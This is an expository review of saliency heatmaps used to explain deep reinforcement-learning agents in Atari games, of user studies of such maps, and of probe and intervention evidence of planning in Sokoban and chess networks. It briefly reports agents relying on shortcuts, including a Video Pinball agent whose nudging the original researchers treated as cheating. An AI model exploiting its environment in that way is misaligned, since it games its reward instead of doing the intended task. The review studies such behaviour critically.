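They first checked the impression that nearby enemies are brighter by correlating each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. If the impression is right, the correlation should be negative. With object masking, one of the five enemies had a correlation of −0.275, another had 0.119, and two were close to zero. The paper gives −0.298 for the fifth, but this is probably a misprint, because the p-value beside it, 0.35, would fit a correlation of about −0.03.

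The researchers then moved enemies closer to the player or farther away and measured the enemies' saliency again. The correlations between distance and saliency ranged from −0.063 to 0.039, and none was significant. Distance therefore seems to have had little or no effect on these maps.

They wrote that the other two methods showed no correlation either, but their tables partly contradict this. In the maps made by blurring, all five correlations in ordinary play were negative, from −0.19 to −0.32, and highly significant. The impression that nearby enemies were brighter therefore had some basis for this method, although distance explained at most about 10 percent of the variation. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one enemy still had a significant correlation, at −0.126. Most of the pattern in ordinary play may have come from something that tends to accompany closeness, such as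 where in the maze the player meets an enemy.

The game makes this experiment harder to interpret. According to Tosch and colleagues, the enemies in Amidar seem to follow fixed loops, probably stored as a list of positions. An agent can therefore learn when each passage is safe without working out how far away an enemy is. If a researcher moves an enemy that follows such a list, it jumps to its next listed position when play resumes. ToyBox also has enemies that chase the player on sight, and agents trained against those would have more reason to respond to distance.

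As in Breakout, Atrey and colleagues measured saliency but not the behaviour named in the hypothesis. An agent might avoid a moved enemy even if the enemy's saliency didn't change, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent fails to avoid nearby enemies.

### Breakout agents on altered boards

Other researchers have changed Breakout and measured how well agents play, without making saliency maps. Kansky and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained an actor-critic agent called A3C on ordinary Breakout and tested it on altered versions without further training. They compared it with their own system, which learns rules for how objects move and uses them to plan.

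With the paddle raised by a few pixels, the A3C agent averaged 0.6 points, compared with 41.4 for the planning system. With an obstacle in the middle of the screen, which forced the player to aim around it, the averages were 9.6 and 35.2. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give A3C's score in the normal game. The agent had trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what later studies used, so it may not have played well even without the changes.

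Another of their experiments tested aiming more directly. Hitting bricks of some colours earned a point, and hitting others lost one. The bricks were placed randomly during training, but in the test all the good ones were on one half of the wall and all the bad ones on the other, so the score roughly indicated where the agent sent the ball. A3C averaged −3.8 and the planning system 5.8. Both had trained until they stopped improving, so a lack of training is a less likely explanation for A3C's low score here. The researchers concluded that A3C had no preference for the good half, although its scores varied widely (standard deviation 7.6).

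Foley and colleagues found that their PPO agents' skill at returning the ball carried over to new situations better than their skill at aiming it. The researchers launched the ball at a wide range of angles, many of which the agents had probably never encountered. The agents coped with most of them, except horizontal launches, in which the ball never reaches the bricks or the paddle. With nearly vertical launches, the better-trained agent sometimes bounced the ball straight up and down off the centre of the paddle without making progress. The same agents kept sending the ball to one part of the screen regardless of where the nearly finished tunnel was.

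### Larger tests on modified Atari games

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested six kinds of agent on 17 Atari games and 32 modified versions. Most of the changes were meant to make the game easier, or at least no harder, for people. The agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames. The scores below are averages of the middle half of the test games, which reduces the influence of unusually good or bad games. IMPALA is an actor-critic method with a more complex network than the other two.

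| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, original | 123 | 391 | 303 |
| All bricks red | 144 | 413 | 247 |
| Paddle and ball red | 4 | 4 | 76 |
| Pong, original | 19 | 18 | 9 |
| Opponent waits after returning the ball | −15 | −15 | 6 |
| Space Invaders, original | 4,173 | 1,406 | 11,514 |
| Shields moved by one pixel | 1,314 | 1,533 | 10,415 |
| Shields moved by three pixels | 475 | 1,158 | 8,252 |
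| Kangaroo, original | 9,669 | 13,525 | 6,244 |
| Enemies removed | 19 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers also recruited more than 120 people, who practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both versions. On average, they did better on the modified version in 13 of the 15 games tested. Blüml and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned shortcuts, choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons.

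In Breakout, turning the bricks red had no clear effect on the DQN, but turning the paddle and ball red reduced its score to almost nothing. The brick result doesn't necessarily conflict with the brick-recolouring test in which DQNs' scores collapsed, because red is already one of the wall's colours and the network sees only shades of grey.

That collapse is better evidence about the network's vision than about its strategy. A network that receives a grey picture registers the new colour only as a change in brightness, so a ball that is obvious to a person may be faint in the network's input. If the agent can't find the ball, it can't carry out a tunnel strategy, even if it has one. A PPO agent that received masks of where the objects were, and so was unaffected by their colour, scored 259 in the original game and 256 with the red paddle and ball.

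The Pong result is more informative because it separates two cues that normally go together. The opponent follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's. In the modified version, the opponent stays still after returning the ball until the agent has hit it back. The DQN went from winning nearly every point to losing most of them. In the earlier experiments by Delfosse and colleagues, a PPO agent's score dropped from 16.0 to −12.6 in the same test. PPO agents trained on the modified game reached 18.1, so it wasn't too hard to learn.

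Both research groups took this to mean that the agents were using the opponent's paddle to work out where the ball was. In earlier work, hiding the opponent had also left agents unable to catch the ball, which supports this explanation. The saliency maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that followed the ball. They showed which objects mattered but not what the agent used each one for.

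In Kangaroo, an agent could score low on an easier version of the game even if it had learned an effective strategy for the original. The player is meant to climb to a baby kangaroo but can also earn points by punching monkeys, which Blüml and colleagues noted agents tend to prefer. Removing the enemies makes the climb safe but also removes the monkeys, so an agent that relied on punching them would score almost nothing. Delfosse and colleagues found that even PPO agents trained for 10 million frames on the version without enemies scored 0, so the easier game gave them little to learn from.

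These results are strong evidence against the claim that the agents understand their games, but weaker evidence about what the agents do in the original game, where a shortcut can be part of a reliable strategy. None of the modified versions of Breakout tested whether an agent aims at the tunnel, or whether the cloud above the bricks is related to such aiming.

### A test for the cloud

In the form that Atrey and colleagues recommend, the claim about the cloud would be that the space above the wall is salient, so the agent has learned to recognise an open route to it and therefore sends the ball towards the tunnel. Their list of published claims includes a rival explanation from Nikulin and colleagues, who saw attention stay near the top of the Breakout screen after the ball had moved away and speculated that their agent "simply strikes wherever it has managed to strike already".

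A test should be able to tell these two explanations apart. One could train several DQNs on ToyBox's Breakout, since its pictures are not identical to Atari's, and save 200 states from each network's late games. In every state, the left-hand tunnel should be open and the ball should be below the wall and falling. Each state then gives three boards:

1. **Tunnel on the left.** The wall stays as it is.
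2. **Tunnel on the right.** The wall is a mirror image, but the ball and paddle stay in place.
3. **No tunnel.** Bricks fill the left-hand column, and the same number are missing from the undersides of other columns, where their absence doesn't open a route.

All three boards have the same number of bricks. If training counted every brick as one point, they also have the same number of points left to win, so the points remaining can't explain a difference in Q-value. The displayed score should also be the same on all three boards. The edited wall has to appear in all four input frames, or bricks would seem to appear or vanish while the ball was falling.

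The ball follows the same path down to the paddle on all three boards. If the researcher turns off the agent's random moves, any difference in where the ball goes next must come from the network's response to the wall.

**Relevance.** This is the total relevance above the wall, before dividing by the brightest pixel, and its share of the Q-value:

c = R_above / Q

If opening a tunnel raises Q from 8 to 12 and the relevance above the wall from 2 to 3, c, the share of relevance above the wall, stays at 25 percent. The relevance there has grown only because the total has grown. If c also rises, the network's estimate now depends more on that part of the screen, as far as LRP can show.

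The highest Q-value is the network's estimate of the points still to come. The differences between the four Q-values just before the ball reaches the paddle show how much that estimate depends on the choice of move.

**Ball placement** is the ball's horizontal position when it next reaches the height of the wall's bottom row. The geometry of the game may favour some columns, so the comparison should include a simple program that always returns the ball, but with a random part of the paddle. If this program sends the ball to the left-hand column 10 percent of the time and the DQN does so 40 percent of the time, the DQN favours that column. With 200 returns per board and shares near 40 percent, a difference of less than about 10 percentage points between two boards could easily be due to chance.

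The main possible results would be as follows:

| Where the ball goes | Relevance above the wall and Q-value | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No column more often than with random returns | Both higher when either tunnel is open | The network expects points from an open route, but the agent doesn't aim at it |
| Left on all three boards | Neither changes | The agent habitually hits the left side, and the cloud is a fixed response to the location |
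| Left on all three boards | Both higher only when the left tunnel is open | The agent tunnels on the left and the network values the result, but the wall may not guide its aim |
| Left, and more often when that tunnel is open | Both higher only when the left tunnel is open | The agent has a strategy for the left tunnel that responds to the wall |
| Whichever side is open | Both higher when either tunnel is open | The agent has a general tunnel strategy |
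| Whichever side is open | Q-value higher, relevance unchanged | The agent aims at tunnels, but the cloud is not evidence of this |

The board with the tunnel on the right is the more useful test of whether the agent digs as a strategy or sends the ball left out of habit. An agent trying to get the ball above the wall should use the open tunnel instead of starting a new one on the left. The board with no tunnel can't be used to tell the two apart, because an agent trying to reopen the left-hand column and an agent that always sends the ball there would both keep hitting it.

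If a network often saw tunnels on both sides during training and still ignored the open one on that board, the failure would be good evidence against a general tunnel strategy. If it had seen them only on the left, the failure would show only that its strategy was limited to that side. The researcher should therefore record which columns the agent opened during training, and test each network separately, since one may have learned to tunnel on the left and another on the right.

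If the interpretation by Lapuschkin and colleagues is right, the agent must favour the left-hand column more than random returns would, and the relevance above the wall must increase when a route is open. The ball doesn't have to follow the tunnel to the right. Either prediction could fail, and testing both with six networks would take 3,600 short runs, each of which could stop when the ball reached the wall.

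## How researchers and other viewers read heatmaps

Few researchers have tested the strategies they read from heatmaps. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map, and collected claims that used the maps as evidence about agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. All 46 treated a bright area as something the agent was focusing on. Forty of them also explained the agent's behaviour by what it had learned, but only three came with a further experiment.

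Annasamy and Sycara suspected that their Ms. Pacman agent had memorised positions in the maze, so they put an extra pellet next to a path it had taken in training. The agent went past without eating it. In Space Invaders, they inverted a triangle of enemy ships. The agent kept shooting from the left end as before and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that their agent for Seaquest, the submarine game, had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. They let it play several games and found that suffocation was its main cause of death.

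The 87 percent is less surprising than it looks, because Atrey and colleagues selected papers that used maps to explain behaviour. The claims are also unevenly spread, with 17 of the 46 coming from one paper by Yang and colleagues and another eight from Greydanus and colleagues. The lack of testing is more informative, since nine of the 11 papers tested none of their listed claims.

The survey did not cover LRP, so the claim about the cloud in Breakout is not among the 46. But the same approach still seems common. Beylier and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers typically make maps for a single agent in a few situations, inspect them by eye and interpret the agent's strategy.

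### Subjective, untestable and biased readings

Atrey and colleagues found three faults in these claims: subjectivity, unfalsifiability and cognitive bias.

The readings are subjective because a saliency method has no definition of a concept such as "aiming", so viewers have to supply their own, and these may differ. In the racing game Enduro, the player must overtake a set number of cars each day. Yang and colleagues noticed that when only 13 cars remained, one of their maps shifted from the cars to the counter, and they wrote that "the agent celebrates in advance". But the agent gets no reward between reaching the target and the start of the next day, so the counter may have lit up just because it helps predict that the points are about to stop.

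Some claims are unfalsifiable, meaning no observation could show them to be wrong. Atrey and colleagues give an example from Zahavy and colleagues, who wrote that their Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy and shot at it. It is unclear what result would show that the agent had not misunderstood.

The cognitive bias comes from the way people learn games. They sort what they see into kinds of objects and work out how those objects affect one another, and researchers tend to assume that an agent does the same. In a frame of Ms. Pacman, Yang and colleagues' maps marked two ghosts at the upper right and the player's figure at the middle left. They wrote that the agent "therefore" stayed on the left to collect pellets safely. The maps may show that both the ghosts and the figure influenced the network's output, but the researchers inferred that this was why the agent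 stayed on the left. The agent might have stayed there for the pellets, or because it had memorised the route.

The claim about the diver can be rescued by rewriting it in the form that Atrey and colleagues recommend:

{diver} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {to respond to divers as it does to enemies}, resulting in {firing at divers about as often as at enemies}

To test this, one could take a few hundred states with a diver in front of the submarine and make two more versions of each, one with an enemy in the diver's place and one with empty water. If the agent fired at divers about as often as at enemies, and much more often than at empty water, the result would be consistent with the claim. If it fired no more often at divers than at empty water, the claim would be wrong. The comparison with empty water matters because an agent that fires constantly will also hit many divers.

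### Spotting a planted cue

Studies of other viewers mostly test whether heatmaps help people with no training in AI. Greydanus and colleagues gave viewers a relatively easy task. They trained agents to copy an expert's moves and added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame. For one group of agents, the hint pixels showed the expert's most likely move. The control agents got random hints, so they had to learn from the game itself. Both kinds of agent reached human level or better, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The heatmaps showed a clear difference in all three games tested. Maier and colleagues point out that this is the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps.

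They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without heatmaps and then with them. After each pair of videos, they asked which agent had the more robust strategy. The number who chose the control agent rose from 11 to 18, and the number who chose the agent with the useful hints fell from 15 to 8. Five couldn't tell either time. Before seeing the heatmaps, about two thirds of the students said the agent with the hints based its decisions mainly on the ball, and afterwards about two thirds said it based them mainly on the hint pixels.

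The heatmaps helped, although 13 of the 31 students still did not pick the control agent. The study had no group that watched the plain videos twice, so some students may have changed their minds just because they had a second look. The cue was also easy to interpret, because the hint pixels were not part of the game. A student who saw them light up could guess that something was wrong without knowing the agent's strategy. The test concerned which object the network uses, and the answer was already known.

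### Describing an agent and predicting its moves

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, set a harder task using a simple strategy game they had built. The agent had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. The 124 participants were not computer science students and had never taken a course in AI. The researchers divided them into four groups, which saw heatmaps, reward bars, both or neither.

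Reward bars split a Q-value by the type of reward it predicts:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here c is a type of reward, such as points for destroying an enemy fort or a penalty for damaging a friendly one. The agent had a separate network for each of six types. Participants could compare the bars for different actions to see the gains and losses the agent predicted for each action. The heatmaps showed how much these predictions changed when the researchers altered an object, for example by turning a friend into an enemy.

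At the end, the participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Only the group with both heatmaps and reward bars scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers compared everyone who had seen heatmaps with everyone who had not, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). The same comparison for reward bars showed a significant difference (p = 0.012).

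Heatmaps and reward bars also helped people notice different things. Of the 15 participants who mentioned the agent behaving differently when it was close to dying, 10 had seen heatmaps. All eight who noticed that the agent was unreasonably afraid of harming its allies had seen reward bars. That fear was a flaw in the agent's predictions of future score, which the bars displayed directly.

The participants also predicted each move before they saw the explanation for it, so the heatmaps could help only if people had learned from earlier ones. Their accuracy varied a lot between decisions and did not improve with practice in any group. At three decision points, the group with both aids did worst and the group with neither did best. Some participants tried to take everything into account, while those without explanations used a simple rule that happened to be right, such as attacking the weakest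 enemy. At another decision point, everyone who had only reward bars was wrong, but some participants who also had heatmaps worked out that the agent's own health was important.

Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that these results come from one simple game with a time limit for each decision. Their tutorial may also have affected how people interpreted the heatmaps, because it compared them to "where the eyeballs of the AI fall". The comparison involves the same assumption that Atrey and colleagues found in all 46 claims.

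In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) asked people whether a heatmap matched a clip of Pacman they had just watched. Accuracy rose from 56.5 percent in the first half of the trials to 65.5 percent in the second. Guessing would give about 50 percent. People can therefore learn to connect heatmaps with what happens in a game, but they could do this by matching the positions of objects, without understanding why the agent moved as it did.

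Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, combined LRP heatmaps with strategy summaries, which show how an agent behaves in a few selected situations. The summaries give viewers an overall picture, and the heatmaps are supposed to explain individual decisions. The heatmaps seem to have been the weaker of the two. Three of the four researchers later worked on Septon, Huber and colleagues' *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), which describes heatmaps as "lacking" for this purpose, based on the 2021 study, and replaces them with reward decomposition, the method behind reward bars. The 2022 team preferred this method partly because the bars come from the values the agent uses to choose its moves, whereas a heatmap is calculated afterwards.

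### Naming an agent's goal

The study closest to the question of strategy is *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained four DQN agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward. One was rewarded for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as quickly as possible. The researchers then asked 100 people to name an agent's goal from an explanation of its behaviour. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation.

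| Explanation shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| The agent's next move, in words | 28.7% |
| SARFA heatmap | 22.5% |

Of the 400 answers people gave with heatmaps, 22.5 percent were correct, while guessing would give 25 percent. The difference is too small to show that the heatmaps made people worse at the task, but there is no sign that they helped. Thirty-three people got all four heatmap questions wrong, and guessing would produce about 32.

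For all four goals, the answer that people chose most often after seeing a heatmap was wrong. When the agent was trying to lose a life, for example, the most common answer was that it was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that the objects people consider important for a given goal differ from those the network relies on. A viewer who sees bright dots may assume that the agent is trying to eat them, although an agent with another goal might also depend on the dots.

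People were also too confident. They said they were confident or very confident in 188 of the 400 heatmap answers, but only about 24 percent of those answers were right. Their ratings of how well they had understood the explanations were unrelated to their accuracy. Researchers who only ask people whether a heatmap helped them could therefore get a favourable result even if those people had learned nothing from it.

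In the study by Puri and colleagues, SARFA maps helped chess players solve puzzles. That is compatible with the Ms. Pacman result because the tasks differed. The chess players already knew the goal and had to find a move, so it helped to know which pieces mattered. In Ms. Pacman, people had to infer the goal from what mattered for one move. A written description of the next move did little better than a heatmap, which suggests that part of the difficulty was having information about only one decision.

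The study has other limits. Some participants found the explanations or the task confusing, and the researchers did not check whether participants kept paying attention. The agents sometimes played badly even when judged by their own goals. A video of a whole game with heatmaps might have worked better than a still image. The study also did not test LRP maps.

### One game with a heatmap, or many without

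Lapuschkin and colleagues claimed that a heatmap of one game can replace watching many. As support, they cited their example of horse photographs, in which source tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade, and called this "clear evidence that model analysis from observations does not work".

The hint-pixel experiment is good support for part of this argument, because the agents looked the same in play and the heatmaps revealed which ones relied on the hints. But in both this experiment and the tag example, the heatmap highlighted an object that should not have mattered, and the researchers could confirm that it did. Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag, and Greydanus and colleagues had added the hint pixels themselves. A heatmap can't mark a goal in the same way, because a goal is not an object on the screen.

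In the Ms. Pacman results, a short video of the agent playing was the most useful of the four explanations, which also counts against the claim that observation doesn't work. These results don't directly test the researchers' argument, because the researchers were experts who compared LRP heatmaps with the play over a whole game. A direct test would give one group of experts a single game with heatmaps and another group many games without them, then ask both to name the goals of agents trained with known rewards.

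### How "understanding" lost its quotation marks

Lapuschkin and colleagues described their Breakout agent more cautiously in the supplement than in the main article or the press. In the supplement, they put "understanding" in quotation marks and said the agent's failure to serve a new ball showed that it "still lacks some deep understanding" of the game. In the main article, they wrote that one can "beautifully observe learning of strategic behavior" in Breakout, and their discussion lists the game as an example of strategic decision making without mentioning the failure.

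The press announcement went further. The Bernstein Network's *How intelligent is Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), which carries the text from TU Berlin and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, quotes Wojciech Samek, one of the researchers, as saying that the systems "quite clearly 'understood' the concept of the games". A day later, *How intelligent is artificial intelligence?* (2019), from SUTD, the Singapore university where another of the researchers worked, had no quotation marks around "understood" and said that the AI "clearly understood the concept of the game". The two texts differ in wording throughout, so a translator or an editor, rather than Samek, may have made the change. Neither text mentions the failure to serve.

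Klaus-Robert Müller, another of the researchers, warned in the announcement that perhaps half of the AI systems in use relied on "Clever Hans" strategies, which give the right answer for the wrong reason. But the announcement presented Video Pinball, like Breakout, as a game in which the AI had learned a "smart" strategy, whereas the main article had treated the nudging in Pinball as cheating.

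## What would count as evidence of a plan

Whether the Breakout agent plans its tunnel depends on what its network computes before each move. Watching the agent play can't answer the question, because training can produce far-sighted moves in a network that never looks ahead. Researchers have found evidence of look-ahead in networks that play chess and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and one could adapt their methods to Breakout.

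### Far-sighted moves from stored values

Suppose the ball is about to reach the paddle, and the agent can send it left or right. On the left, one more hit will open a tunnel and bring 20 extra points 100 decisions later, which is a little under seven seconds of play. On the right, the agent will get 2 extra points after 10 decisions. If γ is 0.99, the two options are worth

left: 20 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7.3

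right: 2 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 1.8

An agent whose Q-values include these amounts will go left. It doesn't have to work out what happens over the next 100 decisions, because training has already passed the value of the later points back to the current state, one step at a time.

Even a lookup table, which can't simulate anything, could dig tunnels this way if it were large enough to list every situation with a number for each action. A planning agent would get the same 7.3 by predicting the coming moves and adding up the discounted points, and it would make the same choice.

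A change in the rules could distinguish an agent that plans from one that looks up learned values in a table. If hitting bricks from above stopped earning points in Breakout, the agent using the table would keep sending the ball to the tunnel until further training lowered the values for those moves. The planning agent could stop as soon as its predictions included the new rule.

Lapuschkin and colleagues considered both planning and the design of the training as explanations of the tunnel. They thought the agent's failure to serve a new ball supported the training explanation.

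The lookup table shows that training can produce a tunnel-digging agent without planning. But training might also have produced look-ahead, so the table doesn't rule it out. The agent's failure to serve is only modest evidence against look-ahead. An agent that compared the futures of "right" and "fire" should have noticed that "right" led back to the same frozen screen, but it might look ahead well on familiar boards and badly on nearly empty ones.

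### What a plan requires

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) counted an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This is stricter than look-ahead, which doesn't require the agent to evaluate anything.

To show either, a researcher has to decode future moves or states from the network's internal activity, and that information has to be present before the agent acts on it. Changing the information must also change the behaviour as predicted. For example, replacing the activity for "left column next" with the activity for "right column next" should make the ball go right.

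Decoding a future event from a network's activity isn't enough to show that the network is planning, because the future often follows from the present. When the ball is flying up towards the wall, its position and direction determine which brick it will hit. One could therefore predict the brick from the activity of any network that tracks the ball, even if the network doesn't use that prediction.

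A heatmap provides none of this evidence. LRP divides a Q-value among the pixels of four frames that have already appeared, so the map cannot show future moves or their order. For example, the cloud above the bricks cannot show whether the network represents the ball going there next. LRP also changes nothing in the network. Blurring changes the input, but it tests only whether the output depends on part of the picture, not whether the network represents what comes next.

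Heatmaps could still help researchers choose which neurons to check first for information about future moves. Beylier and colleagues restarted LRP from individual hidden neurons, and the same technique could identify neurons that draw much of their relevance from the tunnel or the space above the wall. Bush and colleagues, citing Atrey and colleagues, chose not to use saliency maps because interpreting them can be subjective.

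### Clusters of states in a DQN

Zahavy and colleagues mapped Breakout states by grouping them according to a DQN's internal activity. The states in which the agent was digging its tunnel formed three clusters: one with the ball heading towards the tunnel, one with the ball on the right, and one with the ball bouncing back after hitting bricks. When the researchers drew arrows between successive states, all the arrows from these clusters to the later ones passed through a single point, where the tunnel was finished.

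They called the digging phase an "option", meaning a stretch of behaviour with its own conditions for starting and stopping. They also concluded that the DQN had learned an internal model of the game without being explicitly trained to.

To find such structure automatically, they wrote a program that grouped the states into 15 to 25 clusters, then recorded how often play passed from one cluster to another, how long this took, and how much reward it brought. They used these figures to calculate a value for each cluster, and the values were very similar to the DQN's own estimates. None of 10,000 models with random clusters scored better than the one they chose.

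This agreement is good evidence that the clusters summarise the play well, but it isn't evidence of a plan. The researchers' program calculated the transitions between clusters from recorded games. Suppose it finds that the digging cluster leads to the open-tunnel cluster after 50 decisions, with no reward on the way, and that the open-tunnel cluster is worth 20. It will then value the digging cluster at about 12.1. A DQN with accurate estimates will give nearly the same figure, whether or not it represents what comes after the digging. Some of the agreement was also built in, because the researchers used the DQN's values to form the clusters and chose a model partly for its agreement with those values.

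The order of the clusters doesn't show that the DQN looks ahead. The game passes through its stages in order, so clusters of similar activity would follow that order even if the network represented only the current screen. To test whether the DQN represents the open tunnel while it is still digging, one would have to decode the open tunnel from its activity during the digging. Zahavy and colleagues did not try this, and they did not alter the activity to see whether the play changed.

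### Decoding a route in Sokoban

Bush and colleagues gathered much stronger evidence of planning in an agent that plays Sokoban. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid with walls. Since the player can't pull a box, one bad push can make the level unsolvable.

Their agent was a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), an actor-critic design that is model-free, like a DQN, but has a memory. It had three recurrent layers, and each layer's memory was a grid of 8 by 8 positions, one for each square of the board, with 32 numbers at each position. Before every move, the agent ran through the three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. It received the contents of the squares as symbols instead of a picture. After 250 million training steps, it solved 97.3 percent of levels it had never seen.

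The researchers guessed that the agent might plan by representing two facts about each square: the direction in which it will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. For both, the possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. They tried to decode these answers with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the network's activity. For each answer k, a probe calculates

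l_k = w_k · g

Here g is the list of 32 numbers at one position, and w_k is a list of 32 learned weights. The probe predicts the answer with the highest l_k. It has only 160 weights in total, so it can do little more than extract information that is already in g.

On most squares the right answer is "never", so a probe that always gave this answer would be right about four times in five for the agent's movements. The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score. The F1 score for an answer is 1 only if the probe finds every case of that answer and doesn't give it anywhere else, and the macro score is the average of the F1 scores for the five answers.

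In the third layer, this average was about 0.85 for the agent's movements and 0.87 for the box pushes. Baseline probes that received only the contents of the same square scored 0.23 and 0.25. When the eight surrounding squares were included, probes of the agent's activity scored 0.90 and 0.94, and the baselines scored 0.46 and 0.52.

When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some examples, the paths grew forward from a box or backward from a target. In others, the agent seemed to replace a short, blocked route with a longer one. These examples are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, and the researchers describe them as suggestive.

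They also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation. The predictions decoded from its activity improved during this time. The agent was therefore forming its route before it moved, and the extra computation brought that route closer to what it later did. A DQN can't benefit from waiting in this way, because the same four frames always produce the same Q-values.

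### Rewriting the route

To find out whether the agent used these representations, Bush and colleagues changed them during play. They added a probe's weights to the activity at a chosen position:

g′ = g + w_k

Adding the weights for an answer to the agent's activity pushes that activity towards the answer. Researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent took by default, and a long one. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for a direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of similar size.

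| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure comes from 200 levels, although these were 25 designs, each rotated and reflected in eight ways. The random weights succeeded surprisingly often, and their success varied a lot between sets, so disturbing the network can be enough to change the agent's route. The probe weights still worked much better, especially in the third layer.

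The weights for "never" seem to do more than repel the agent from certain squares. The researchers marked only the start of the long route, and the agent completed the rest. In their examples, the decoded arrows elsewhere on the board also changed to follow the new route.

A further experiment used 200 levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent solved most of them if it had time to stand still first, and none otherwise. Adding suitable probe weights could replace the extra time. This is harder to explain as mere disturbance, because the added weights helped the agent solve levels it would otherwise have failed. In the second layer, however, the weights for box pushes did no better than random ones.

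This evidence meets the requirements for a plan fairly well, though it is least certain for evaluation. It also shows that model-free training doesn't rule out planning. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in other DRC designs, in an agent based on a ResNet (a common image-recognition design), and in a DRC agent that played Mini PacMan. They wrote that it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

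### Look-ahead in a single pass

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence that a network can look ahead even when it chooses each move in one pass. The paper studied the network that proposes moves for the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, without the engine's usual search. A DQN also chooses its move in one pass, through five layers and with no memory, so the chess result only partly answers the doubt that a DQN is too simple to look ahead.

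They selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. For each one, they altered the position slightly so that the original best move was no longer as good. They then copied the activity for one square, at one layer, from the altered position into the original one. If this made the network much less likely to choose the correct move, the activity that was replaced must have contained something the network needed.

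One important square was where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. Replacing that square's activity in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a drop in probability from 50 to 13 percent. Among the 61 squares that were not involved in the alteration and were not landing squares for the player's two moves, the one with the largest effect reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average. A probe could also identify the player's second move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for probes trained on a network with random weights.

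So a network can look ahead in a single pass, but this one has 15 layers and 109 million weights, over 60 times as many as the Breakout DQN. It also learned by imitating the results of an earlier model's search, whereas a DQN has no search to imitate. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they chose positions where look-ahead was likely and didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later reported that the network processes positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, but that its look-ahead depends heavily on the position.

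Look-ahead also doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to find out whether look-ahead had failed or been overridden. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. If so, a bad move is weak evidence that a network cannot look ahead, and so is the Breakout agent's failure to serve.

### When a probe finds too much or too little

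If an agent never moves at random in a deterministic game, its future moves are predictable in principle from the current state. A powerful enough probe could work them out from the screen alone, so probes have to be simple, and researchers compare them with probes trained on the raw input or on an untrained network. The Sokoban baseline was rather weak because each of its probes received only one square or a small patch, while the agent's activity at that position could include information from the whole board. The interventions are therefore more convincing than the probe scores.

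Another worry is that researchers could find a "plan" wherever they look for one. Bush and colleagues partly tested this by looking for a different kind of plan, a list of the actions the agent would take up to ten steps ahead. Probes with 10,240 weights did only slightly better than their baseline. The researchers therefore rejected the hypothesis that the agent plans this way, which shows that the method can give a negative result.

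But a negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one. The network might represent its plan in a form that a linear probe can't read, or in terms that nobody has thought to test. Failing to decode a tunnel from a DQN would make a plan less likely, but wouldn't prove there was none.

### Looking for a tunnel plan in a DQN

Bush and colleagues outlined how their method could apply to a Breakout agent but did not run the experiment. They suggested decoding which bricks the agent will remove over the next ten hits, checking whether these build up into a planned hole through the wall, and then changing the agent's internal activity to make it drill somewhere else.

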